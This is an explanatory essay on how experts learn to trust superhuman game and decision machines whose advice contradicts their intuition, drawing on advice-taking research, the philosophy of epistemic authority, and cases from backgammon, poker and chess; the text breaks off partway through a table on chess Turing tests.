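# How people come to trust superhuman machine advice that contradicts their intuition

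## What it means to trust an adviser stronger than oneself

In several fields, machines now give better advice than the best human experts. Programs for chess and Go beat every professional, and computer systems have overtaken specialists at particular tasks in medicine, weather forecasting and mathematics. Much of the advice matches what a good expert would have done, so it is easy to accept. It is harder to accept when a machine that is right more often than any expert recommends something an expert thinks is a mistake, such as a move that teachers warn against or a diagnosis that does not seem to fit the patient.

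The machine's track record, meaning the observed results of its past advice, then gives the expert reason to follow the advice, while her own training gives her reason to refuse. If she follows it, she may make an error she had foreseen. But if she refuses whenever the advice looks strange, she will follow only advice she would have given herself, which is the least useful kind.

### Trust and reliance

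A machine is superhuman at a defined task if its results are better than those of the best humans. It may still make errors, and it may be poor at closely related tasks. Trust is a person's belief that the machine's advice is good. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, whether or not they trust it. Lee and See's engineering review, *Trust in automation* (2004), distinguishes the two because other factors also affect reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to engage it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also rely on machines for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload. Yet researchers tend to measure both trust and reliance by counting how often users follow the machine, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional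 Human-AI Alignment* (2026), so many published findings about trust are actually about reliance.

Overriding a machine means seeing its recommendation and deciding otherwise. Overreliance, also called automation bias, means following the machine when it is wrong and one's own judgment or a check would have been better. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in after its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe the opposite failure in paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people choose human judgment over an algorithm that performs better, and algorithm appreciation when people give the same advice more weight if it is attributed to an algorithm rather than a person.

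*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts every acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance, which is reasonable if the person could have spotted the error. But someone who always follows a machine that is right 95% of the time will accept wrong advice on one question in twenty, and may still do better than she would by any other method available to her.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the machine's accuracy from case to case. Suppose a machine is right 99% of the time on routine cases and 60% on rare ones. A doctor who trusts it equally on both has what Lee and See call poor resolution, even if her overall level of trust is correct. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) proposes measuring the resulting behaviour by how often a person accepts correct output and how often she catches incorrect output. Someone who follows the machine blindly scores 100% on the first measure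 and 0% on the second.

### What a game engine does

Some of the clearest examples of a stronger adviser are game engines, programs that choose moves and score positions. A typical engine searches through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, dropping most branches early as unpromising. The search can seldom reach the end of the game, so the engine evaluates the position where each branch stops, giving it a number that expresses an advantage in pawns or points, or a chance of winning. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move, and recommends the first move with the best number. Programmers once wrote the evaluation by hand, assigning values to features such as a knight or a sheltered king. Many engines now learn it through self-play, starting with more or less random moves, playing an enormous number of games against themselves and adjusting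 their evaluations to better predict who wins. This training can work without any human games, in which case nothing ties the program to human ideas of a good move. A player who consults an engine gets a move, a likely continuation and a number, which is an estimate rather than a proof, but no reasons for the move.

### Measuring how far advice moves people

Where advice comes as a number, psychologists can measure reliance directly. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

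weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 ignores the advice and a weight of 1 adopts it. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of historical events, showed them another student's estimate for each, and let them answer again. One question was when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student first answers 1905, sees an adviser's 1830 and settles on 1890. The estimate has moved 15 years out of a possible 75, so the weight is (1890 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 0.2. (The canal opened in 1869. Going halfway would have put the student within two years of it.)

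Yaniv paid participants for accuracy, but they still gave advice an average weight of only 0.27. He explains this by saying that people can recall the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's. If he is right, the problem should be worse with a machine that offers no reasons. He also found that advice lost weight the further it lay from the first estimate, which suggests that people will discount surprising advice more heavily. In six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that very near advice also got little weight. People often kept their first answer after receiving such advice but became more confident in it, so advice can have an effect even when its measured weight is 0.

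A weight of about 0.5 is sensible for advice from an equally good adviser, but too low for advice from a much better one. If both parties' errors are independent and unbiased, and the machine's typical error is a third of the person's, the weight that minimises the squared error is 0.9. But many decisions, such as choosing a chess move, don't allow this kind of compromise.

### When the two disagree

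Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, an expert is right 70% of the time and a machine 95%. Suppose also that these rates hold for the question at hand, that the two make their errors independently, and that the expert has no other clue about who is right this time. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that only the machine is right is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, and the probability that only the expert is right is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. They therefore disagree 32% of the time, and the machine is right in 0.285 / 0.32, or 89%, of those cases.

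This figure depends less on the assumption of independence than on the assumed accuracy rates. If all the machine's errors fell on questions the expert gets right, the machine would still be right in 86% of their disagreements, and if they all fell on questions she also gets wrong, it would be right in 100%. But if the expert is right 99% of the time on some kind of question and the machine is still right 95% of the time, then, assuming independence again, the machine has only a 16% chance of being right when they disagree, and she should keep her own answer.

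So far, the expert has known how often the machine is right. Now suppose she is unsure whether it is right 95% or 60% of the time and thinks the two equally likely.

| | Strong machine (95%) | Weak machine (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right, expert wrong | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 |
| Expert right, machine wrong | 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 | 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 |
| Any disagreement | 0.32 | 0.46 |

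The weak machine disagrees with her more often, since she is usually right. A disagreement alone therefore lowers her belief that she has the strong machine from 50% to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.46), or 41%. If the machine then proves right, her belief rises to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.18), or 61%. If it proves wrong, her belief falls to 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.28), or 11%, and the machine would have to be right in five further disagreements to bring it back above 50%.

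An expert who trusts a machine less because its advice seems strange is therefore being reasonable, provided she does not know how good the machine is. Until the outcome is known, she should give the machine about a 60% chance of being right, well below 89%. If the strange advice turns out well, it should then raise her trust, but whether she reaches that point depends on how soon anyone can learn the outcome.

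### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a philosophical defence of the rule behind this arithmetic. He argues that one should defer to an adviser in proportion to how likely the adviser would be to be right if the two disagreed, judged without using one's own reasoning about the disputed question. In Elga's example, you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, equally well as far as either of you knows, and never learn the results. If you were 70% confident that you were right each time you disagreed, you would end up nearly certain that you were the better judge, with no evidence except your own verdicts. An expert who counts every disagreement with a machine as the machine's mistake makes the same error.

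Elga does not recommend complete deference. He takes his probability of rain from the weather forecaster, but if she predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Similarly, if two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one calculates a share of $28 and the other $280, the first can reasonably stand by $28, because even before doing the sum, one expects that an absurd-looking answer is probably wrong. Whether the same holds for a superhuman machine depends on how often its absurd-looking advice has turned out to be bad.

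Linda Zagzebski goes further in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that the fact that an authority believes something replaces one's own reasons on the matter rather than adding to them. She compares this to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being in a hurry. The book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a second condition, that the reason does not depend on the content of the belief. If the authority had believed something else, one would have had reason to believe that instead.

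Zagzebski relies mainly on an argument from track records that she takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone who gives the authority extra weight but sometimes sides with herself will keep making mistakes at her own higher rate in those cases. In the worked example, the expert is right 95% of the time if she always follows the machine, but about 89% of the time if she overrides it in a quarter of their disagreements, picked without skill. Zagzebski also cites experiments with a light that flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time, while people guess green 75% of the time and are right 62.5% of the time.

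Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, answers that these arguments support following the authority but not discarding one's own reasons. Someone who kept those reasons but always gave the authority's advice more weight would get exactly the same results. She adds that some policies would do better than constant obedience, such as following the authority except when one knows that it is wrong. Zagzebski allows an exception for outrageous advice. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient may trust her own belief that this is too many more than she trusts the doctor's authority. To Lackey, that just sounds like weighing reasons, and it is hard to see how advice could seem outrageous to someone who had set her own reasons aside.

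Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, argues that an authority may not have considered everything the other person knows. He retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, without giving a reason. Bocheński complied, though he had good reasons for his plan and no sign that the instructor had weighed them. Jäger also thinks that replacing one's own reasons with an authority's judgment is bad for understanding, since a pupil who drops her reasons never learns which of them was wrong.

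Lackey and Jäger seem to have the better argument about reasons, but it settles less in practice than one might hope. Making exceptions helps only if the expert is right in more than half of the cases where she makes them, and in the worked example she is right in 11% of all disagreements. She would have to be remarkably good at telling from her own sense of certainty when the machine is wrong. Grundmann, who defends the replacement view, holds in *Preemptive Authority* that seeming outrageous is not in itself a reason to reject expert advice, because some outrageous expert judgments are true.

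Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this dispute to machines and argues that users should add the machine's advice to their own reasons. The user still defers by default. She holds back if the question lies outside the machine's validated domain, if the machine shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has reasons that the machine plausibly did not take into account. The last exception is the riskiest, because an expert about to override a machine is likely to believe she has such reasons.

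All of this assumes some way of telling how good the adviser is, a question Elga calls huge and explicitly sets aside. People can judge an adviser on four grounds. The first is its track record, which requires enough cases and someone to record the outcomes. The second is its explanations, which let an expert examine the advice on its merits but can persuade without being true. The third is independent checks, such as playing the move out or verifying the proof, which test a single piece of advice without relying on the machine. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath's point that experts are easiest to identify where such a check exists and is not itself in dispute. The fourth is acceptance by other experts, which is the easiest to consult but is no more reliable than whatever convinced them.

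## Backgammon and poker: changing expert theory in games of chance

Backgammon and poker players learn the outcome of a decision within minutes, but the outcome is poor evidence of whether the decision was good, because a sound move often loses to the next roll or card. Even the result of a whole match can be misleading. In 1979 BKG 9.8 beat the world backgammon champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1, becoming the first program to beat a world champion at any board or card game. Its programmer describes the match in Berliner (1980), *Computer Backgammon*. Yet Bill Robertie, a former world champion, later estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class players, where an ordinary win is worth one point. His estimate appears in Tesauro (1995), *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, the main account of TD-Gammon, the program that changed how experts open the game.

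### TD-Gammon and the opening 4-1

Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s. It is a neural network, in effect a long formula with adjustable weights, that estimates from a position how likely each side is to win an ordinary game or a gammon (a double win, scored when the loser has not taken any checkers off the board). It learned by playing against itself, adjusting its weights after every move to bring each estimate closer to the next one, and the last estimate closer to the actual result. A version that started with no knowledge of good play needed 200,000 games to match Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from recorded expert games. He then added hand-made measures of features that experts consider important, and the new version was stronger than any earlier program.

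TD-Gammon was not yet stronger than the best human players. In 1991 it lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, and a later version lost to Robertie by a single point over 40 games. Luck can easily shift a 40-game total by ten points or more either way, so the later version could have been somewhat better or somewhat worse than Robertie. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, analysed dozens of the program's games and concluded that it judged positions far better than he did, although he still played some technical positions better. The program was arguably superhuman at judging positions, but it had no winning record for experts to go by.

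TD-Gammon's most famous disagreement with expert players concerned the first move. Backgammon players move their checkers in opposite directions around a board of 24 points. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker hits it, sending it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point hold it, which stops the opponent from landing there. Each player numbers the points from her own finishing end, so her two rearmost checkers begin on the 24 point.

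Suppose she opens with a 4-1. She will normally use the 4 to move a checker from the 13 point to the 9 point, and the argument is about how to play the 1. She can slot, by moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point and leaving it alone. If the opponent misses it, she can add a second checker next turn and hold the most valuable blocking point on her side of the board. However, 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit it, which sets her back 20 steps in the race, and four more hit the checker on the 9 point. Or she can split, by moving one of her two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point, for a small gain at little risk.

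Players had split for at least a century and a half, according to Robertie (2006), *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*. Then, in the 1960s and 1970s, chess masters and other newcomers in the New York clubs developed a style based on building long blockades, and they slotted instead. They won, and by the end of the 1970s one could play a whole tournament without seeing anyone split. Their success was weak evidence for the slot itself, since they may have won for other reasons. Malcolm Davis also did very well in those years with a more balanced game, but others dismissed his results as luck, as The Gammon Press, a backgammon publisher, recalled after his death.

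TD-Gammon split with a 4-1, and also with a 2-1 and a 5-1, where players face the same choice.

### Rollouts

Robertie reported the program's preference in the magazine *Inside Backgammon* in 1992, along with a rollout that supported it. In a rollout, a computer plays the game to the end thousands of times from the position after each candidate move, using different dice and choosing the moves for both sides. The average result estimates the move's value in points per game. A single decision took several hours of computing.

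A rollout is a better test than the program's initial evaluation, because it depends on how games end. TD-Gammon's evaluations were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, though it still chose well because its errors on similar positions were similar and mostly cancelled out. But a rollout is not a fully independent check, because the program's own play produces the results. If the program plays some kind of position badly, its rollouts will undervalue moves that lead there.

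Some top players raised this objection. When the opponent hits a slotted checker, the player more often ends up in a back game, a defence in which she holds points deep in the opponent's territory and waits for a late hit. The early programs played back games very badly. In *Opening Rolls*, Woolsey (1995) gave this as one reason not to trust rollouts completely. He added that rollouts left out the doubling of stakes and that luck could distort even large samples. He still judged the split clearly better with a 4-1, and about equal to the slot with a 2-1.

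The sceptics were partly right. Robertie writes that as later programs improved at back games, the slot rose in value with all three rolls. It became the better play with a 2-1 and came close with a 5-1, but the split stayed ahead with a 4-1. After a 4-1, the other checker is on the 9 point and already gives the player a good new blocking point with 30 of her 36 possible next rolls, so she gains little from the further risk of slotting. After a 2-1, the other checker only reaches the 11 point, where it is much less useful, so slotting is worth the risk.

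Sources disagree about how much better the split is with a 4-1. Robertie calls the margin substantial, but Keith (2006), in *How to Play the Opening Rolls*, estimated it at 0.0087 points a game in a rollout with a strong program. The slot won slightly more games in that rollout, 50.0% against 49.8%, but lost a gammon one percentage point more often. If Keith's figure is right, a player would have to try each play hundreds of thousands of times at the board to distinguish the difference from luck, and she would probably reach the wrong answer if she counted only wins.

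Tournament players adopted the split without waiting for that. According to Tesauro, a few top players tried it after Robertie's article and had some notable successes, and others quickly followed. By 1995 the slot had almost disappeared from tournaments. It remained more common online, where Keith's survey of games from 1994 to 2004 found that players split 74.5% of their opening 4-1s and slotted 20.3%.

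*Split or Slot?* (Gammon Press, 2015) describes players who saw the play of three opening rolls change, concluded that slotting was nearly always an error, and then missed strong slots later in the game. They had copied the machine's move without learning the reason for it, which they needed to judge when to slot.

Experts also came to accept rollouts on plays that no one had tested in tournaments. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon selected a different play, which moved two checkers off a defensive point that experts valued and onto one they thought inferior. Its rollout estimated the gain at nearly a tenth of a point, more than ten times Keith's margin for the 4-1, and Tesauro reports that most experts were willing to accept that it must be right. But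 when Whyte (1997) wrote in an online discussion that a strong enough program's rollouts would be "the truth" for practical purposes, Brian Sheppard replied that he had been arguing against "blind acceptance of rollout data".

### What a poker solver computes

In poker the players cannot see each other's cards, so a good strategy must also avoid revealing them. A solver is a program that looks for a strategy no opponent can exploit. Such a strategy exists if there are two players and one wins what the other loses. Whoever follows it will at least break even on average against any opponent, provided the players take turns in the better seat. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to choose at random, with equal odds for each option. Game theorists call a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only her own strategy.

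*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes the method behind the strongest poker programs. After each hand of self-play, the program calculates how much more or less a player would have won with each alternative to the decisions made. It keeps a running total of these differences for every action and chooses actions with high totals more often in later hands. In the two-player game, the average of all its strategies approaches an equilibrium.

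The program's strategy usually involves some randomness, so it will bet a given hand one time and hold back with it another. Darren Elias, a professional who played against one such program, told AFP (*AI program beats pros in six-player poker*, 2019) that people try to do the same but most cannot do it in a perfectly random way.

Bluffing at the right rate protects a poker player from being exploited. Suppose the pot holds $100 in the last round of betting, and a player who has either an unbeatable hand or nothing bets $1,000. Her opponent must risk $1,000 to win $1,100, so calling (matching the bet) breaks even if 48% of such bets are bluffs. If she bluffs exactly that often, he does equally well by calling or folding and cannot exploit her. With a bet of $50, the right share of bluffs would be only 25%.

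### Two bets that experts thought poor

Professional poker players used to bet between a quarter of the pot and the full pot, and occasionally one and a half times the pot. Libratus, a two-player program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, sometimes bet many times the pot. Brown explains in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, that good players had long avoided such overbets because they associated them with bad players, who bet everything for no reason. In the example above, however, a bad player's mistake is making the bet with the wrong mixture of hands, not the size of the bet.

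In January 2017, Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands, according to Fortune (2019). They lost even though the researchers gave them a record at the end of each day of every hand the program had held. A player normally sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. Brown recalls professionals with the second-best possible hand thinking for five minutes about whether to call an overbet. After losing, the professionals said that using more overbets was one of the main things they would take away from the match. Brown, describing the influence of his own program, says such bets have since become much more popular at high stakes.

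In 2019, Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program that plays poker against five opponents at once. With that many players, its training method no longer guarantees an equilibrium, and playing one might not be wise anyway, so the program has to be judged by its results. Thirteen professionals, five at a time, played 10,000 hands against it. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* reports that Pluribus won about $480 per 100 hands. The standard error was about $250, even after Brown and Sandholm statistically corrected for luck. They could not apply this correction to the human players, and luck affected those results so much that no individual professional's win rate was statistically significant.

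Pluribus made donk bets far more often than professionals did. In a donk bet, named after "donkey", slang for a weak player, someone who called a bet in one round opens the next round with a bet of her own. Convention recommends that she check (pass without betting) so that the earlier bettor can bet again, perhaps as a bluff, and then raise if her hand is strong enough. Betting first can make sense when the new card is more likely to have helped her than the earlier bettor, who may also check if she does. Experts also teach that most players should not enter a hand by just matching the minimum bet, and Pluribus did this early in its training but gradually stopped. Pluribus had learned this expert rule without any human games to copy, so its departure from another deserved some attention.

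Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that the researchers kept Pluribus's code private because it could have disrupted online poker. Players could study overbets with other programs. A commercial solver shows how often to make each bet with each hand in a given situation, so a player can learn which hands to overbet without losing money on the wrong ones. Brown says that professionals now all train with poker programs and that supplying these programs has become a big industry.

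### Ideal and actual opponents

Professionals who study solvers still depart from them against weak players. Frank Lantz, who writes the blog *Donkeyspace*, says that "if you're playing perfectly against a drunk tourist, you're playing badly." Suppose the tourist calls half of all $1,000 bets into a $100 pot. A bluff then wins $100 half the time and loses $1,000 the other half, an average loss of $450. The professional should bet only her strong hands, although under the unexploitable strategy, 48% of those bets would be bluffs.

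She can do this and still trust the solver completely, because its advice is for play against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and she knows that this one does. Her case fits well with Lange's exception for reasons that the machine did not take into account. Deviating is still risky, because Brown and Sandholm point out that a player who shifts her strategy to exploit someone generally becomes exploitable herself, and the opponent may change his play at any moment. She may also have misjudged him from a few lucky or unlucky hands. In 2019, though, people were still better at exploiting opponents than programs, which needed too many hands to learn an opponent's habits.

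Backgammon players can make a similar argument. Keith warns that a rollout only shows which play works best when the computer plays itself, and Woolsey thought that a player might do better with an inferior opening that suited her style. That is plausible for an opening 4-1, where the difference may be less than a hundredth of a point, but it would be a weak reason to ignore a difference of a tenth.

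### What persuaded the players

Tesauro remembers most backgammon players changing their play to follow the winners, while Robertie says that many switched right away because they assumed the computer must be right. In both accounts, the machine's advice came before the tournament victories. Those victories were very weak evidence, no better than the ones that had made everyone slot in the 1970s. The rollouts made the second change of fashion better founded than the first, even for players who only copied the champions.

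Winnings were more informative in poker than in backgammon. Libratus's results over 120,000 hands were good evidence that its overall strategy was better than the professionals', but they could not show which of its bets had earned the money. A program can win overall and still make some poor bets. Conversely, TD-Gammon was right about the 4-1 before it could beat Robertie. For overbets, the professionals had also found for themselves how hard they were to answer, and solvers later let players examine the bet separately.

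## Chess: from suspicion of Deep Blue to the engine as judge

Chess players trusted machines with tactics, the calculation of short forced sequences, long before they trusted them with strategy. Chess has no chance or hidden information, so if a machine recommends giving up a queen because checkmate follows in four moves, anyone can play out the replies and see whether it is right. Strategic advice is harder to check because a pawn advance may not matter until thirty moves later, and by then many other decisions could explain the result.

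### The 1997 match

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played six games in New York against Deep Blue, an IBM machine that examined up to 200 million positions a second. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. According to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), most experts expected him to score at least four points again.

Kasparov won the first game. Near the end, with two of his pawns close to becoming queens, Deep Blue moved a rook to the far end of the board, where it did nothing to stop them. The game ended one move later. In Foo's radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014), Murray Campbell, one of the machine's builders, explains that a bug made the program play a random move instead of the one it had been about to play, which would have held out longer. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind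 the move. Boyd quotes the writer Nate Silver's view that Kasparov took it as a sign of superior intelligence and that it shook his confidence.

The evidence for this story is weak. Campbell was guessing at Kasparov's state of mind, and Kasparov, through his aide Mig Greengard, called the idea ridiculous and said the move had not affected him.

Kasparov's reaction to the second game is much better documented. Deep Blue had squeezed him into a passive position and could invade with its queen, which would have led to a big advantage, according to The Independent's commentary. Instead, the machine exchanged a pair of pawns and put its bishop on a central square. Kasparov believed that computers did not pass up material for a quiet move like that. In his Time article *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he credited the machine with "a very human sense of danger".

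At the time, Kasparov suspected that a human was helping Deep Blue. Chabris reports in *Brave New Chess World* that, when asked after the third game whether people had intervened, Kasparov recalled the illegal goal that Diego Maradona scored against England in 1986 and attributed to the hand of God. He also demanded the machine's logs. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, IBM took a long time to release them in full, and its refusal of a rematch did nothing to calm suspicion. The appeals committee and almost all independent observers thought the charge was unfounded.

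Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer scientists, attributed the bishop move, which had seemed to show a sense of danger, to a longer calculation. The program at first rated the queen invasion highest, but that move's score fell as the program searched deeper, because Kasparov would get active play in return for the material. It spent about 15 minutes on the decision instead of the usual three, and found that the bishop move kept the gains without allowing him that play.

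Kasparov then resigned in a position he could have drawn. Giving up a piece would have let him force perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the opponent cannot escape. Deep Blue had allowed this because the sequence ran slightly deeper than its search. Kasparov wrote that he had "trusted the machine's calculations" and assumed it would not miss such a thing, even though he thought it too weak to have found its best move in the same game.

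Trusting it was the more damaging error. He expected to lose anyway, so he could have tested it without risk by trying the sacrifice. Not doing so was overreliance in the strict sense.

Greengard describes Kasparov's bewilderment at an opponent that could "play like God, then play like an idiot" within one game. A person who can find the bishop move can probably find the draw too, so a human player's best moves are a fair guide to the rest of their play. Deep Blue's best moves were a poor guide because its search went deep enough to find the bishop move but stopped a few moves short of the draw.

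Spectators also judged the machine by human standards. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster on IBM's team, said after the second game that people had seen beautiful chess, not computer chess. Chabris thought masters who did not know the players would take Deep Blue, playing White, for the grandmaster and Kasparov for the computer. Later in the match, some of the audience booed the engineers.

Deep Blue won 3½–2½, and IBM then retired it. Six games are weak evidence that the winner is the better player. Two equally strong players who draw half their games each have a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell recalls thinking that a drawn match was the most likely outcome. Kasparov therefore had some reason to doubt that the machine was better than he was, but no reason to accuse its makers of cheating. He was still shouting "Machine cannot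 beat me!" at a journalist in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?* He later withdrew some of his accusations.

### Good at tactics, weak at strategy

Kasparov had prepared for Deep Blue by following what he called the conventional wisdom, which was to avoid early confrontation, play slowly and wait for the machine to make strategic mistakes. This approach failed him after the first game, but it remained reasonable against most engines for some years. In 2003 he drew matches with two commercial programs. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5½–½, and it became hard to argue that the best humans were still level with machines.

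People could still improve on an engine's choices. Also in 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that anyone could enter with any combination of players and computers. Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) and Teeming Multitudes (2010) reproduce passages about it from Kasparov's essay in the New York Review of Books. Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop, because the player supplied strategic direction and the laptop supplied the tactics. Several groups of grandmasters entered with several computers each, but two American amateurs with three computers won. They were skilled at making the machines look very deeply into particular positions. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good working method could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

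One tournament is too little evidence for a general rule about methods, and luck may have helped the amateurs. But the result fits what players then believed about engines. The amateurs gained by deciding which positions the machines should spend time analyzing, and they could do this without being better than the machines at choosing moves.

Ordinary players had been learning from weaker machines for much longer. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but remained practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this difference to compare players in the two regions over more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000. Access to chess computers raised a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of strength, by about 11 points. That made a player rated 2,000 about 3% more likely to beat an opponent who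 had been their equal. The Western advantage appeared after 1977 and disappeared after 1989.

Richer countries might have produced better players for other reasons, so Gaessler and Piezunka looked for evidence that computers caused the improvement. Early chess computers played so repetitively as White that owners usually took White themselves, and Western players did improve more with White. Only players weaker than the best computer on sale benefited, and those with few tournaments nearby benefited most. The data record who could have bought a computer, not who used one, so the effect on actual users was probably larger than 11 points.

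The same players became worse at punishing opponents' blunders. They had trained against a machine, which does not get tired and overlook things as their human opponents in tournaments did, so they had little practice at punishing such mistakes.

By 2010 Kasparov thought engines had changed the taste of a generation of players. In the preview of his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he observes that an engine doesn't take style or centuries of theory into account, and that players who trained with one had become almost as free of dogma. They cared whether a move worked, not how it looked. He was then coaching the nineteen-year-old Magnus Carlsen, a future world champion. In ChessBase's *Kasparov on deep learning in chess*, Kasparov recalls that Carlsen never treated the machine as the ultimate source of wisdom, but used it more like a calculator, to verify a judgment he had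 already formed.

### AlphaZero

In December 2017 Google's DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess entirely by playing against itself. After a few hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, and in a 100-game match it won 28 games and lost none. AlphaZero evaluated positions with a neural network, while Stockfish used hand-written rules. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) points out that AlphaZero still searched ahead. But it examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish.

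AlphaZero often played moves that teachers discourage. It gave up pawns with no prospect of regaining them soon, in order to leave the opponent's pieces badly placed for a long time. It also advanced a rook pawn, which starts at the edge of the board, early in the game until the pawn was close to the enemy king. Beginners learn that this wastes time they need for bringing out their pieces. But an advanced rook pawn takes squares away from the king, and may still do so thirty moves later. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan catalogued these habits in their book *Game Changer* (2019), with complete games that let readers follow a sacrifice until it brought an advantage.

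Critics objected more to the conditions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish than to how AlphaZero played. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had run on far more powerful hardware, and Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, criticised the time limit and the settings. In 2018 DeepMind addressed some of these objections with a 1,000-game match, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Peter Heine Nielsen, Carlsen's coach, said the games were like seeing how a superior species would play chess. Kasparov was pleased that AlphaZero had a dynamic style like his own. Carlsen, who won one tournament after another in 2019, said that AlphaZero had influenced him and that he had become a very different player. His results could have had many causes, so his testimony is better evidence of his admiration for AlphaZero than of how much it helped him.

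AlphaZero's sacrifices met much less suspicion than Deep Blue's bishop move had in 1997, although they were at least as odd. By 2017, players already accepted that machines were stronger, and they could test the new style themselves. Volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero's method in a free engine, Leela Chess Zero, and anyone could give it a position and try to refute its choice. Leela was only a partly independent check, since it had learned in the same way, but Stockfish's developers later added a neural network too, and engines came to recommend long-term sacrifices routinely.

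### The engine's score as the standard

Jacobs writes in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that Stockfish's rating is now nearly 800 points above the highest Carlsen ever reached. The comparison is loose, because engines earn their ratings mainly against one another, but no one disputes that Stockfish would win. Researchers therefore use engines to grade human play. Gaessler and Piezunka used Stockfish to grade 21 million tournament moves by "centipawn loss", which is how far each move fell short of the best one, in hundredths of a pawn.

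Spectators do the same while a game is in progress. Kasparov remembers that when a champion blundered, grandmasters in the press room used to take some time to whisper "Mistake!" Now thousands of amateurs shout it as soon as the engine's evaluation drops. He thinks players have lost some respect as a result, although the game has also become more interesting to watch.

At the 2019 World Cup, Alexander Grischuk made a queen move on his 14th turn that put him almost three pawns behind in the engine's evaluation, about the value of a bishop or knight. Online viewers called it a terrible blunder. His opponent, Ding Liren, thought for nearly seven minutes but missed the winning reply, and the game ended in a draw. Shah (2019), an international master, worked through the winning line, which depended on a quiet rook move seven turns after the reply. Several tempting alternatives along the way would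 have given up the win. The viewers were right that Grischuk's move was a mistake, but wrong to conclude that two of the world's best players had overlooked something easy. The engine calculates its evaluation as if the opponent will find every move, and the number doesn't measure how hard those moves are to find.

Shah had once made a similar error himself. Over breakfast in 2015, he told the grandmaster Pentala Harikrishna that Harikrishna had been lucky, because a bishop move by his opponent would have left him in deep trouble. Harikrishna asked what would have happened if he had simply castled. Shah had no answer. He had checked the bishop move with an engine, but he had never looked at castling because it was not among the engine's top three replies. He later found that the engine's evaluation was correct, but at breakfast he had not known why.

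### What players mean by a computer move

Commentators on the 1997 match used the phrase "computer move" for clumsy moves that no good player would consider, and they enjoyed mocking them. Players now also use it for a very strong move that a person would not think of, perhaps because it breaks a general principle or can be justified only by a long calculation. The phrase can therefore be an insult, a compliment or an accusation of cheating.

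Eisma, Koerts and de Winter tested whether players can recognise such moves in *Turing Tests in Chess* (2024). At Delft University of Technology, 24 players each played eight five-minute games from level positions, two against each of four hidden opponents. The opponents were a person; Maia, a neural network trained to imitate human players; Stockfish at full strength; and Stockfish at a low setting that makes it play inferior moves now and then. Every reply took ten seconds, so players could not identify an opponent by its speed.

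| Opponent | Games in which players judged it an engine | Games in which players judged it human |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 14 | 34 |
| Maia | 15 | 33 |
| Stockfish, weakened | 30 | 18 |
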